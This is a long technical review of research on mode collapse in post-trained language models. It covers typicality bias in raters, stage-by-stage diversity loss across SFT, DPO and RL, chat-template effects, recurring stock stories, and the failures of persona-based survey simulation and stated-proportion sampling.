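*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which studies whether models favour their own answers, uses a stricter match. It treats two answers as equal in quality if their overall scores from automated judges are close enough. To check this method, three domain experts independently grouped answers that seemed equally good, and the final groups were decided by majority vote. These groups agreed with the automated scores on 79.8% of difficult borderline cases.

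The same design could improve a test of typicality bias, although it would not fully remove the problem. If experts or model judges also prefer typical text, they will give the more typical answer a higher quality score. When they rate two answers as equal, the less typical one may then be better. A task such as inventing a person has no answer key, so any measure of quality depends on somebody's judgement.

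Nik Khah and Bahreini encountered the problem when they tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They used Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model. In one method, they raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, which made the stories less predictable by 0.77 nats per token on average. In another, they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They then read four pairs from each method without knowing which story was which.

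Raters preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. In one of those three, a character has a map that shows a river, learns that the river has not existed for centuries, and is then asked why it is missing from the map. A rater who prefers the other story in that pair isn't necessarily biased towards familiar writing.

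The sample is small, and the researchers chose four of the pairs for their especially wide gaps in predictability. Median coherence was also about the same for the two groups of stories. Still, the exercise shows that a comparison of likelihoods can easily become a comparison between sound texts and broken ones.

### Why the distinction affects personas

Raters might prefer likelier text because they are biased toward it or because they correctly judge it to be better. In both cases, training raises the probability of whatever receives a higher reward, but the two explanations have different consequences for a group of answers that are all good.

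The theory requires that raters prefer familiar text even among coherent biographies, which would make a less typical persona, such as a welder, rarer after training. The published tests do not isolate this preference. Raters could instead dislike unlikely text only because some of it is incoherent. Training would then remove the incoherent biographies and leave the coherent ones, including those of welders and schoolteachers, in roughly their original proportions.

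A suitable comparison would use biographies that are equally fluent and plausible but differ in how often the kind of person they describe appears in ordinary writing. It would also have to separate the effect of the person described from the effect of the wording. A base model may give a biography a low probability because it describes a welder, or because it describes a schoolteacher in an unusual style. A preference for conventional style could lead a model to generate different people who all sound the same, while a preference for familiar people would reduce the variety of people it generates.

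*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a different measure of familiarity to test whether reward models favour the style of a particular language model. It compares how likely a response is under that model with the average for a panel of other models, so text that is easy for every model to predict doesn't score higher. This isolates one model's style, but it also removes much of the general typicality that Zhang and colleagues want to measure.

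### Likelihood per token and likelihood of a whole text

The estimates of α from HelpSteer cannot go directly into the formula for γ, because the theory uses the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens, while the regression uses the average per token. The difference is large for anything longer than a few words.

Suppose one of two 200-token biographies is likelier by 0.1 nats per token. Multiplying that per-token difference by the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 gives a reward gap of 0.057, so raters should prefer the likelier biography about 51% of the time. Multiplying the whole-text difference in log-probability, 20 nats, by the same estimate gives a gap of 11.4, which would mean that raters prefer it by almost 90,000 to 1.

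The derivation can accommodate a per-token reward if all the answers have the same length. For answers of n tokens, the exponent becomes

γ = 1 + α/(βn).

With the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 for α and a β of 0.1, γ is about 1.03 for a 200-token biography. Putting the same values directly into the original formula would give a γ of 6.7.

An exponent of 1.03 can still have a noticeable effect, because the probabilities of long texts vary enormously. In the HelpSteer pairs, a response that was one standard deviation more typical had odds of 1.42 to 1 of being rated more helpful. Training with β at 0.1 would raise that ratio to the tenth power, multiplying the response's odds by about 33. But for the two biographies that differ by 0.1 nats per token, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.8. How much typicality bias narrows a set of personas therefore depends on how much acceptable biographies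 differ in likelihood per token, which the HelpSteer data don't show.

For a one-token answer, such as a choice on a survey form, the two versions of the formula are identical and γ would be 6.7, which could severely collapse the answers a model gives in persona. But the estimate of α comes from written responses to general requests, and there is no evidence that raters would show the same preference when judging a single letter or number.

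### Length as a further complication

Averages per token can also distort comparisons between short and long texts. The first few tokens are often hard to predict because the subject is not yet clear, and they make up more of the average in a short text. When Nik Khah and Bahreini scored stories without their prompts, the one-word story "Silence" appeared very unpredictable, at 6.2 nats per token. They corrected this by placing the prompt before each story. The equation used by Zhang and colleagues also conditions on the prompt, but their regression does not control separately for length. If longer answers are easier to predict per token and raters prefer them for their detail, part of the estimated α could reflect length.

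The preference for length creates a different problem for the version of the theory that uses whole-text likelihood. Each additional token lowers the probability of the whole text, so a reward for high total likelihood would favour very short answers. But reward models often give long responses high scores whether or not they are more helpful, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026).

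The equation also assumes that each unit of log-likelihood adds the same amount to the reward. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier research in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range, and very likely text tended to be repetitive. Zhang and colleagues avoid such cases by limiting their argument to meaningful responses of equal quality. A straight line may be a reasonable approximation for those responses, but the HelpSteer regression cannot show that the relationship stays linear up to the single most likely answer.

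### Sharpening does not create new favourites

Raising probabilities to a power leaves their order unchanged. If a base model writes more schoolteachers than welders, and both are equally good answers, sharpening increases the schoolteachers' lead but cannot reverse it. The theory also predicts how much the lead should grow. When γ is 2, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 and odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. Researchers with both a base model and its tuned version could check whether one value of γ fits all pairs of equally good answers.

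The name Leo's exaggerated lead in the French stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected is consistent with this pattern, since Leo also ranks first in the civil registry. But the registry is only a rough substitute for a base model's probabilities, because names in fiction need not follow names in the population.

Janus's random-number results fit the theory less easily. Sharpening davinci's slight preference for 42 would have produced more 42s, but text-davinci-002 favoured 97. This is not a clean test of the theory, because text-davinci-002 had a different base model and was not trained with RLHF.

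The recurring story about Elias and a lighthouse is a clearer example of a favourite that came from something other than rater preference. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. A model can learn such a pattern by imitating thousands of similar stories in its training data. Raters may then reinforce the pattern, but their preference for familiar text need not have introduced it.

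Typicality bias could combine with other causes. Supervised fine-tuning might introduce a stock character, and preference optimization might make that character more dominant. Jang and colleagues attribute the collapse they observed to instruction-following post-training, an explanation that does not require raters to prefer typical text. The rating data cannot show how much each stage contributes, because it describes the training data rather than what a model learns from it.

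### A test with model judges

Nik Khah and Bahreini looked more directly at what models learn. They asked whether training that makes a model's own writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing when it judges text. They compared 7-billion-parameter models from two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, before and after SFT and DPO.

Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories written by models from the other family. For each pair, the researchers read the probability that the judge would name story A or story B as better, then swapped the stories and averaged the results. Reading probabilities works even with a base model. A regression estimated how each judge's choices changed with the predictability of the stories, holding length constant.

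Training barely changed the preference for predictable stories. By the central estimates, no trained judge's preference grew by even one percentage point. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs with the widest differences. The OLMo-2 base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, so at least some of the preference came from pretraining.

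These limits are small compared with the HelpSteer result. The story pairs differed by an average of 0.30 to 0.45 nats per token. With the HelpSteer α of 0.57, a rater would choose the more predictable story about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. If DPO had given the judges an additional preference that strong, the study would probably have detected it.

The result still does not refute the theory about human raters. A model trained with DPO may not express the preferences it learned as a writer when it judges a story. The test also used only ten writing prompts. Each pair contained stories from different training stages, so it was hard to separate a preference for predictability from a preference for better-trained writers.

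A direct test would train models from the same starting point on ratings with and without the typicality bias, then compare how varied their output is. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting biased reward models to future work. They still claim in their ICML 2026 abstract that typicality bias "plays a central role in mode collapse", but a correlation in the ratings cannot show how much of the collapse the bias causes.

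## Comparing models before and after each stage of training

Some developers release a copy of their model after each stage of post-training, so researchers can give every copy the same prompts and see when the variety disappears. These comparisons can test the typicality theory, which concerns preference optimization. If the theory explained most of the collapse, a model should keep most of its variety through supervised fine-tuning and lose it afterwards. Four groups that have made such comparisons disagree about which stage removes the most variety.

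### Poems from Tulu-3

Zhang and colleagues tested Tulu-3, an open family of models built on Llama 3.1. They had the 70-billion-parameter versions continue poems under direct prompting and scored the semantic diversity of each version's output. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT, and 10.8% after DPO.

Most of the loss, 24.6 of the 34.6 points, came from SFT, before any preference training. But each stage removed about half of the score it started with. SFT removed 54% of the base model's score, and DPO removed 48% of what remained. The first stage has more variety to remove, so the size of a drop in points depends partly on the order of the stages.

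The base model's score may also overstate how much useful variety its outputs had. Base models don't reliably follow requests, and continuations that go off topic from the poem raise the score because their embeddings are far apart. Some of the drop at SFT could reflect the model learning to stay on task.

### Drawing answers in stated proportions

Jang and colleagues told each model to draw answers in given proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B, so following the instruction required variety. They called each model 200 times for each of five target distributions and averaged the total variation distance (TV) between its answers and the targets. For OLMo-2, TV was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO increased TV by about 0.09 each, and reinforcement learning increased it by about 0.03.

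In three other families, the researchers compared only the base and finished models. TV rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Mistral result fits the typicality theory least well, because public descriptions of that model mention SFT but no RLHF. If those descriptions are complete, the model collapsed without any preference optimization.

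The base models were also unreliable samplers. All three missed both of the uneven five-option targets by at least 0.3. Tuning helped in one case, where the tuned Llama came within 0.02 of a 70/30 target that its base model missed by 0.15.

More training does not by itself cause collapse. Jang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the same base model on trillions of additional tokens but without instruction tuning. Its TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.540.

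Another experiment varied the strength of tuning while keeping the prompt fixed. It subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added different multiples of the difference to the base model. A multiple of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the tuning.

| Tuning update | TV at 0 | TV at 1 | TV at 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
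| Qwen2.5, base to Instruct | 0.198 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The probability of the most likely answer rose along with TV, from 0.40 to 0.55 for OLMo-2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 for Qwen, so the growing error reflects concentration on one answer. Because only the weights changed, this is good evidence that the tuning update itself causes the collapse, even when the update is only SFT. However, the full-strength Qwen model scored 0.459 here and 0.540 in the comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder. Since two measurements of the same model can differ by 0.08, the 0.031 that OLMo-2 gained from reinforcement learning deserves little weight.

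### Three versions of Olmo 3

OLMo's successor comes in several versions that share a base model but went through different training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of its 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, which belong to three lineages:

- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million examples generated by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
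- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT data are about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Each checkpoint generated 16 replies to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics and contested questions about values. The researchers removed any written reasoning and measured the average distance between the embeddings of the final answers. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

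| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost nearly all of its variety at SFT, while Instruct lost a large share at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. Think learned a narrow distribution because it imitated two related teacher models that write similar answers. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources, so it had more variety left to lose at DPO.

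The developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after its own SFT, which complicates the comparison. Instruct's SFT raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%, which is direct evidence that SFT can add variety as well as remove it. But the increase could come from the broader data or from retraining a model that had already collapsed. The researchers did not vary the data while holding everything else constant, and they leave that test to future work.

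RL-Zero kept most of its variety partly because it improved less. It solved 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think. A model judge rated RL-Zero's stories better than the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for both Think and Instruct.

Some of the lost variety was also not worth keeping, because it came from wrong answers, which differ from right ones and from each other. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct answers, about 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions and 57% to 64% on mathematics, but less than 10% on one set of coding problems. Personas can't be filtered for correctness, so the closest comparison is with contested questions about values. On one set of these, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. An automated test still found that its replies often contradicted each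 other, but the researchers could not tell whether the replies expressed different views or were merely incoherent.

### The Zephyr models

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, blames DPO rather than SFT for mode collapse. The main evidence comes from Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B. Liu collected ten replies to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and grouped replies with similar wording. All ten replies fell into one group for 0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

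Those percentages correspond to zero, three and eight questions, so SFT and DPO differ by only five. A second measure gives Liu's conclusion better support. The average entropy of the next token fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so about 70% of the decline came at DPO. But entropy per token can miss collapse at the level of a whole text, as gwern argued about text-davinci-003.

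The grouping method also strongly affects the results. In a larger test of 790 questions, 40% had a single group when Liu compared pairs of letters, and 79% did with embeddings. Liu reports that the letter-pair figure rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity threshold increases from 0.3 to 0.5. But raising the threshold can only split groups, which should not increase the figure, so either the definition or the figures must contain a mistake.

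### Why the comparisons disagree

The following table shows how much of each model's total loss had occurred by the end of SFT. Each total includes all loss up to the last stage measured.

| Model | Task | Measure | Share of loss at SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 15 mixed tasks | Embedding distance | 100% |
| Tulu-3 70B | Poems | Semantic diversity score | 71% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 15 mixed tasks | Embedding distance | 58% |
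| OLMo-2 | Stated proportions | TV | 41% |
| Zephyr | Factual questions | Questions with one group | 38% |
| Zephyr | Factual questions | Token entropy | 30% |

Part of the disagreement arises because the measures detect different things. Suppose ten replies to a question fall into eight groups in the base model, two after SFT and one after DPO. SFT caused most of the loss of diversity, but Liu's measure counts only complete collapse, so it would show a loss only after DPO. An embedding score would show a loss at both steps. Wording can also become more varied while content becomes more similar. When Olmo 3's Think lineage wrote stories, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while the distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

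The task matters too. Two of the groups tested Tulu-3 and got different results. On poems, the 70-billion-parameter version lost more than half its diversity at SFT. On factual questions, Liu found no complete collapse in the 8-billion-parameter version after SFT, and collapse on only one question in 200 after the remaining stages. The two versions differ in size but went through the same kinds of training. The results more likely differ because of the tasks and the measures, a continuous score for poems and a count of complete collapses for factual questions, than because of a real disagreement about Tulu-3.

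The remaining explanation is a difference in the training itself. Think and Instruct had the same sequence of training stages and the same tests, but they lost variety at different stages. Each stage's share of the collapse varies between models, because the amount of variety DPO removes depends on how much remains after SFT.

### What this means for typicality bias

These results rule out preference optimization as the only cause. In Olmo 3's Think lineage, nearly all the loss of variety happened before that stage, and Mistral apparently never went through it. But DPO also reduced variety in Tulu-3, OLMo-2 and Olmo 3's Instruct lineage, so typicality bias may still be a contributing cause.

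Raters' preferences can also affect SFT indirectly. Instruct was trained on answers from GPT models that had already gone through preference training. If raters' bias had narrowed those models' answers, Instruct would have learned the same narrowness without training on any ratings. Raters' preferences could also influence OpenAI's FeedME method, which selected training examples by their ratings. A cleaner test of SFT would use answers written by a varied group of people and not selected by raters.

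A drop in diversity at DPO is not specific evidence for the theory either, because some of the comparisons used to train Instruct came from a GPT judge rather than from people. The theory's more specific prediction is that the base model's most likely answers survive training. A diversity score can't test this because it measures how much variety disappears, not which answers remain.

### Majority preferences and the KL penalty

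Preference training can cause collapse even when raters are unbiased. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes this to the KL-regularized objective, which can make a majority preference almost completely dominant even if the reward model is perfect. The paper calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a biography of a schoolteacher and 40% prefer one of a welder. A reward model that matches these percentages exactly scores the schoolteacher 0.41 points higher, because exp(0.41) is about 1.5, the ratio of 60 to 40. The optimal policy under the RLHF objective then depends on β and the reference model.

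| Schoolteachers in the reference model | β | Schoolteachers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 60% | 1 | 69% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 99% |

Only the first row reproduces the raters' preferences. In the second row, the reference model already has the right proportions, but training multiplies them by the same preference again. In the last two rows, the small β raises the odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, so the minority's choice almost disappears.

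The paper's remedy, preference matching, changes the regularization so that the model's probabilities match the raters' preferences. For example, if training maximized average reward plus the entropy of the model's own output, in nats and with equal weight, the best solution would be proportional to exp(reward). That gives 60% schoolteachers whatever the reference model's probabilities are. This is harder to do with free text, because there are so many possible nonsense strings that even a tiny probability for each one adds up.

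This account and the typicality theory can both be true. Typicality bias would explain why 60% of raters prefer the schoolteacher, and the objective would explain how 60% becomes 98%. But the objective would amplify a majority preference just as strongly if it had another cause, such as real differences in taste. Even a model that matched the raters might not produce a realistic population, because the share of raters who prefer reading about schoolteachers need not match the share of people who are schoolteachers.

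### Chat templates

Neither explanation covers the losses at SFT. One possible cause is the chat template, which wraps each message in special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. During tuning, the model sees this template around every example.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template, keeping the weights identical. Across nine tasks, diversity was higher without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of story completions, removing the template raised the average distance between embeddings from 0.19 to 0.38 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.39 to 0.56 for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model. This Tulu-3 model had been through SFT but not DPO, so the effect does not depend on preference optimization.

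One open-ended task was to generate a random piece of news. The headlines covered sport, health, politics and other subjects without the template, but most were about science with it.

Yun and colleagues changed the template step by step to find out which part reduced diversity. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones recovered only a little diversity. Removing the markers but keeping the plain words "user" and "assistant" recovered more, though the bare instruction still gave the most varied output. They suggest that the format cues behaviour learned during tuning. Consistent with this, the template lowered the entropy of the first part of the reply, before the content could do much to constrain what came next.

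Higher diversity does not make these replies better, because a tuned model without its usual format may drift off the task, much as a base model does. In a separate experiment, the researchers tuned one model with several formats. Performance on mathematics and strict formatting instructions depended on whether tuning and testing used the same format, while performance on knowledge questions was hardly affected.

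The template also can't fully explain the collapse. Jang and colleagues kept the prompt the same while varying the size of the tuning update, and collapse still increased with the size of the update. Karouzos and colleagues tested another aspect of format by stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning. This made the models less accurate on hard tasks but did not restore the variety of their answers. Tuning evidently stores the collapse in the weights, and the template is one trigger. Researchers can test the template's effect by leaving it out when they use an open model, but commercial chat services usually add it automatically.

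### Elias and the lighthouse

Tuning data might also cause collapse by repeating the same material. The best-documented case is the lighthouse keeper Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and an open OLMo model, using five variations of "Write a story." At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51%, "keeper" in 48% and "Elias" in 27%.

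Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the same words in OLMo 3's public training data. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. Not all of these stories are about Elias or a lighthouse, because the list also includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor". Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the frequency of the words in the training data cannot explain their dominance in the output. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe the result as "an end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents, which is a stronger claim than Hamilton and Mimno make.

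"Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in contemporary novels, 53 times in OLMo 3's post-training stories and 2,428 times in the generated stories. A model that reproduced its training stories in proportion would use one of the 11 words in about 4% of its stories. That figure may be too low, because many of the training stories were written for specific requests, such as fan fiction. A bare instruction to write a story may resemble a smaller group of examples in which "Elias" is more common, but the study doesn't report the rate for such prompts.

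The words become more common in the later stages of training:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The DPO count includes only the preferred answer in each pair, so the higher rate of these words could reflect either a preference for such stories or how the models that produced both answers tend to write. Counting the rejected answers too would show whether the words were more common in the preferred ones.

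Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the post-training stories, and that the harmless lighthouse stories are left over. For avoidance alone to raise the share of stories with one of the 11 words from 3.8% to 88.3%, training would have to suppress more than 99% of all other stories.

The name Elias is hard to explain with the simplest form of the typicality theory. It is rare in novels and in pretraining web text, so a preference for text the base model assigns high probability should not have favored it. The rising rates are compatible with SFT introducing the name and preference optimization making it more common, but they don't establish that sequence.

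### Restoring some of the base model's layers

If tuning removes variety by changing the weights, undoing some of those changes might bring it back. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, tried this without any new training. Their method, Selective Layer Restoration, replaces one continuous block of layers in a tuned model with the corresponding layers of its base model.

The researchers chose the block by asking the model for a random digit or letter from a given range, such as 0 to 5, and nothing else. They used the total probability of the valid answers to measure how well the model followed the instruction, and the entropy among those answers to measure variety. They tried every possible block, discarded any that reduced the probability of valid answers to less than 90% of the tuned model's, and chose the remaining block with the highest entropy. The search took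 between 30 minutes and an hour per model on one graphics processor.

The selected blocks were layers 12 to 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12 to 27 in Qwen2.5-7B and 17 to 27 in Gemma-2-9B. In all three families, at least one restored version beat the tuned model on one score and did no worse on the other. Restoring more layers generally increased variety further but produced more invalid answers.

Zhang, Wang and Soh then used the same blocks for poems, stories, jokes, questions with many valid answers, and maths problems that the tuned model had failed to solve. They report substantial gains in diversity across the three families while quality remained high, and further gains when they combined the method with changes to prompting or decoding. The restored model is the same size as the original, so it takes no more compute to run.

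As a comparison, they mixed the base and tuned weights in the same proportion in every layer, which is similar to weakening the tuning in the experiment by Jang and colleagues. The mixtures that did best on the random-character test gave the base model a weight of 85% for Llama, 50% for Qwen and 90% for Gemma. This meant giving up most of the tuning in Llama and Gemma, whereas restoring a block leaves the tuning outside that block intact.

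The method shows that the base model's variety can be recovered and that the changes that reduced it are at least partly concentrated in certain layers. Restoring a layer reverses SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning together, so the method can't identify which stage was responsible. Only people with the weights of both the base model and the trained model can use it. In simulations of populations, the restored model moves back towards the variety of its pretraining text, which may not match the variety of any real group of people.

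### Fine-tuning on people's answers

Training on answers from the population of interest addresses that last problem. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models, two Gemma and two Qwen, on responses to three large surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

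Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median collision ratios (model to human) between 1.6 and 2.9. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective answers as the people. After fine-tuning on enough data, all four models had ratios close to 1 on all three surveys.

The researchers repeated the experiment with CodeNet, a collection of programs that people wrote to solve set problems. They measured how similar two programs were in structure, rather than whether two answers were identical. Before fine-tuning, the four models had ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one wrote more varied programs than the human programmers did. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below, although this result covers only programs with valid syntax.

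A formula explains how the same kind of training can correct errors in both directions. Let p be the human distribution, C(p) its collision probability, and q the distribution a model learns from a limited sample. Training on another sample would give a slightly different q. If b is the difference between the average q and p, the expected ratio is

1 + [variance of q + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b] / C(p).

The first two terms in the brackets are never negative, so they push the model towards collapse. The third is positive when the model puts too much probability on answers that are common among people, and negative when it puts too much on rare ones.

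The survey question with human shares of 40/30/20/10 has a collision probability of 0.30 and shows how the terms combine:

| What the fitted models do | Variance | Σ b² | 2 Σ p b | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the first option | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| Always split evenly | 0 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| Each gives one fixed answer, in the human proportions across models | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

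In the last row, the average across many fitted models is exactly right, but every model has collapsed. A researcher normally has only one fitted model, so an accurate average doesn't help. To measure the terms separately, Skobelev and colleagues trained small models on artificial languages with known probabilities. They fitted 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes and found errors in both directions.

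More data reduces both variance and bias if the model can represent the human distribution and training succeeds. This supports the view that SFT narrows a model when its examples are narrow or too few, and fits the partial recovery of Olmo 3's Instruct lineage. It also shows that a chat model can regain human-like variety on a particular task without starting again from the base model.

A simulated population can have the correct collision ratio and still give wrong answers, as the one with the reversed 10/20/30/40 shares did. Fine-tuning on survey responses helps somewhat, because the training loss penalizes wrong proportions as well as wrong amounts of variety. But it requires enough responses from the people the model is supposed to simulate, and researchers often turn to simulation because they don't have those responses.

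## Asking one persona the same question many times

Researchers who use a commercial chat model usually can't retrain it on survey data or restore its base layers, but they can change the prompt, the sampling settings and the way they turn replies into results. Controlled tests by Jang and colleagues, mostly on GPT-4o, show how much these changes can achieve when each reply is a single word or number.

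### Random numbers and stated proportions

Each test sent GPT-4o the same prompt 200 times at a temperature of 1. When asked for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls, and only 15 of the 100 numbers appeared. When asked for an integer from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. Its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time.

Forbidding the most common answer only made another one dominant. With 42 ruled out, GPT-4o never answered 42, but 37 made up 52% of the answers. With 7 ruled out, 3 made up 71%.

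Other prompts stated the proportions. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. It always gave the answer with the higher percentage instead of varying its answers in the stated proportions. Another prompt asked for 1 half the time and 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o avoided 2, 3 and 4, but it never gave 5 either.

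The software draws the token at random, so a language model only has to give A a probability of 70% and B 30% to pass these tests. Without any instruction about proportions, GPT-4o favoured A by 6.5 nats, or about 665 to 1. Adding the 70/30 instruction widened the gap to 14.75 nats, or about 2.5 million to 1.

Training that scores one answer at a time could explain this result. If a grader compares each answer with a hidden draw from the 70/30 distribution, a model that always answers A matches 70% of the time, while a model that samples from that distribution matches only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers instead, but they did not train a model this way.

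They repeated the tests on five other models. The last column of the table averages the TV from five stated distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, an even draw from five options, and two uneven draws from five options.

| Model | Favourite from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Different numbers given | Average TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 | 0.47 |
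| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 | 0.29 |

Always giving the most likely answer would score 0.54 on these five tasks, so GPT-4o is close to complete collapse. Ignoring the instructions and choosing evenly among the options would score 0.18, better than any of the models scored. GPT-5.4 spread its random numbers much more widely than the other models and came within 0.13 of the 70/30 target, but it missed the two uneven five-option targets by 0.35 and 0.50.

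### The same failure in survey answers

Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, each with a five-point answer scale. They asked GPT-4o every question once for each of 100 personas, then pooled the answers. The total variation distance (TV) between the pooled answers and those of Pew's respondents averaged 0.46.

To find out how much each persona's answers varied, they also asked five personas 20 of the questions, repeating each one 50 times. In 57% of persona-question pairs, every call gave the same answer, and in 80%, the most common answer appeared in more than 90% of calls. The average entropy was only 9% of the maximum for five options, so repeating a question usually added no information.

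The personas might also have been the wrong mix of people. To check, the researchers built a new set of personas for each question from 100 randomly drawn Pew respondents who had answered it. TV was 0.48, not significantly different from before.

They then dropped the personas and asked GPT-4o what percentage of the population would choose each option. This took one call per question instead of 100 and reduced TV to 0.22. On three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, TV fell from 0.44–0.53 to 0.24–0.29. Verbalized sampling, which also asks for answers with probabilities, did about as well on GPT-4o, with a TV of 0.23.

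GPT-4o's descriptions were more accurate than the pooled personas even on the 25 questions where the descriptions did worst, with a TV of 0.34 compared with 0.49. Across all 100 questions, the errors of the two methods were almost uncorrelated.

### Earlier evidence that describing beats drawing

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had already found that models describe a group's opinions better than they simulate them. They used an American opinion survey, a set of cross-national surveys, and their own survey of how likely people were to read particular books. They obtained each model's answers in three ways: asking for percentages, asking for 30 answers in one reply, and reading the probabilities of the answer options. The table gives the average TV between the models' answers and the human answers.

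| Model | Percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus | 0.23 | 0.33 | – |

An even split among the options scored 0.36. The option probabilities did worse for all three models. These probabilities determine the answer when a researcher asks for one reply per call. The comparison is slightly biased against the 30-answer sequences, because even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

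A good description by this standard can still be a poor substitute for a survey. On two of the three datasets, crowd workers who guessed how a group would answer scored 0.25, and GPT-4's percentages scored 0.20. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base social science on people's guesses about each other's opinions, and that the models did only slightly better than people did.

### Why step-by-step reasoning does not help

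Jang and colleagues tried several ways of correcting GPT-4o while still asking for one answer per call. In one prompt they described how lopsided its earlier answers had been, in another they named mode collapse and told the model to compensate, and in a third they included 20 examples in the right proportions. Average TV stayed between 0.43 and 0.52 with all of these prompts. Asking for percentages or for a list of 20 answers reduced it to 0.03.

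One of the failed prompts guided GPT-4o through a standard algorithm for random draws. For a 70/30 split, the algorithm picks a random number between 0 and 1 and answers A if the number is at most 0.7, and B otherwise. The method is correct, but GPT-4o had to make up the random number. Its numbers averaged 0.46 and never went above 0.65, so the answer was A every time.

On an even draw from five options, the invented numbers ranged more widely, from 0.12 to 0.87. But the final answer matched the number in only 37.5% of calls, and in only 20% on an uneven five-option task. Reasoning therefore failed both because the number wasn't random and because GPT-4o often didn't use it. Both problems disappear if GPT-4o supplies only the percentages and ordinary software makes the draw. Meister and colleagues recommend this for models that describe a distribution much better than they draw from it.

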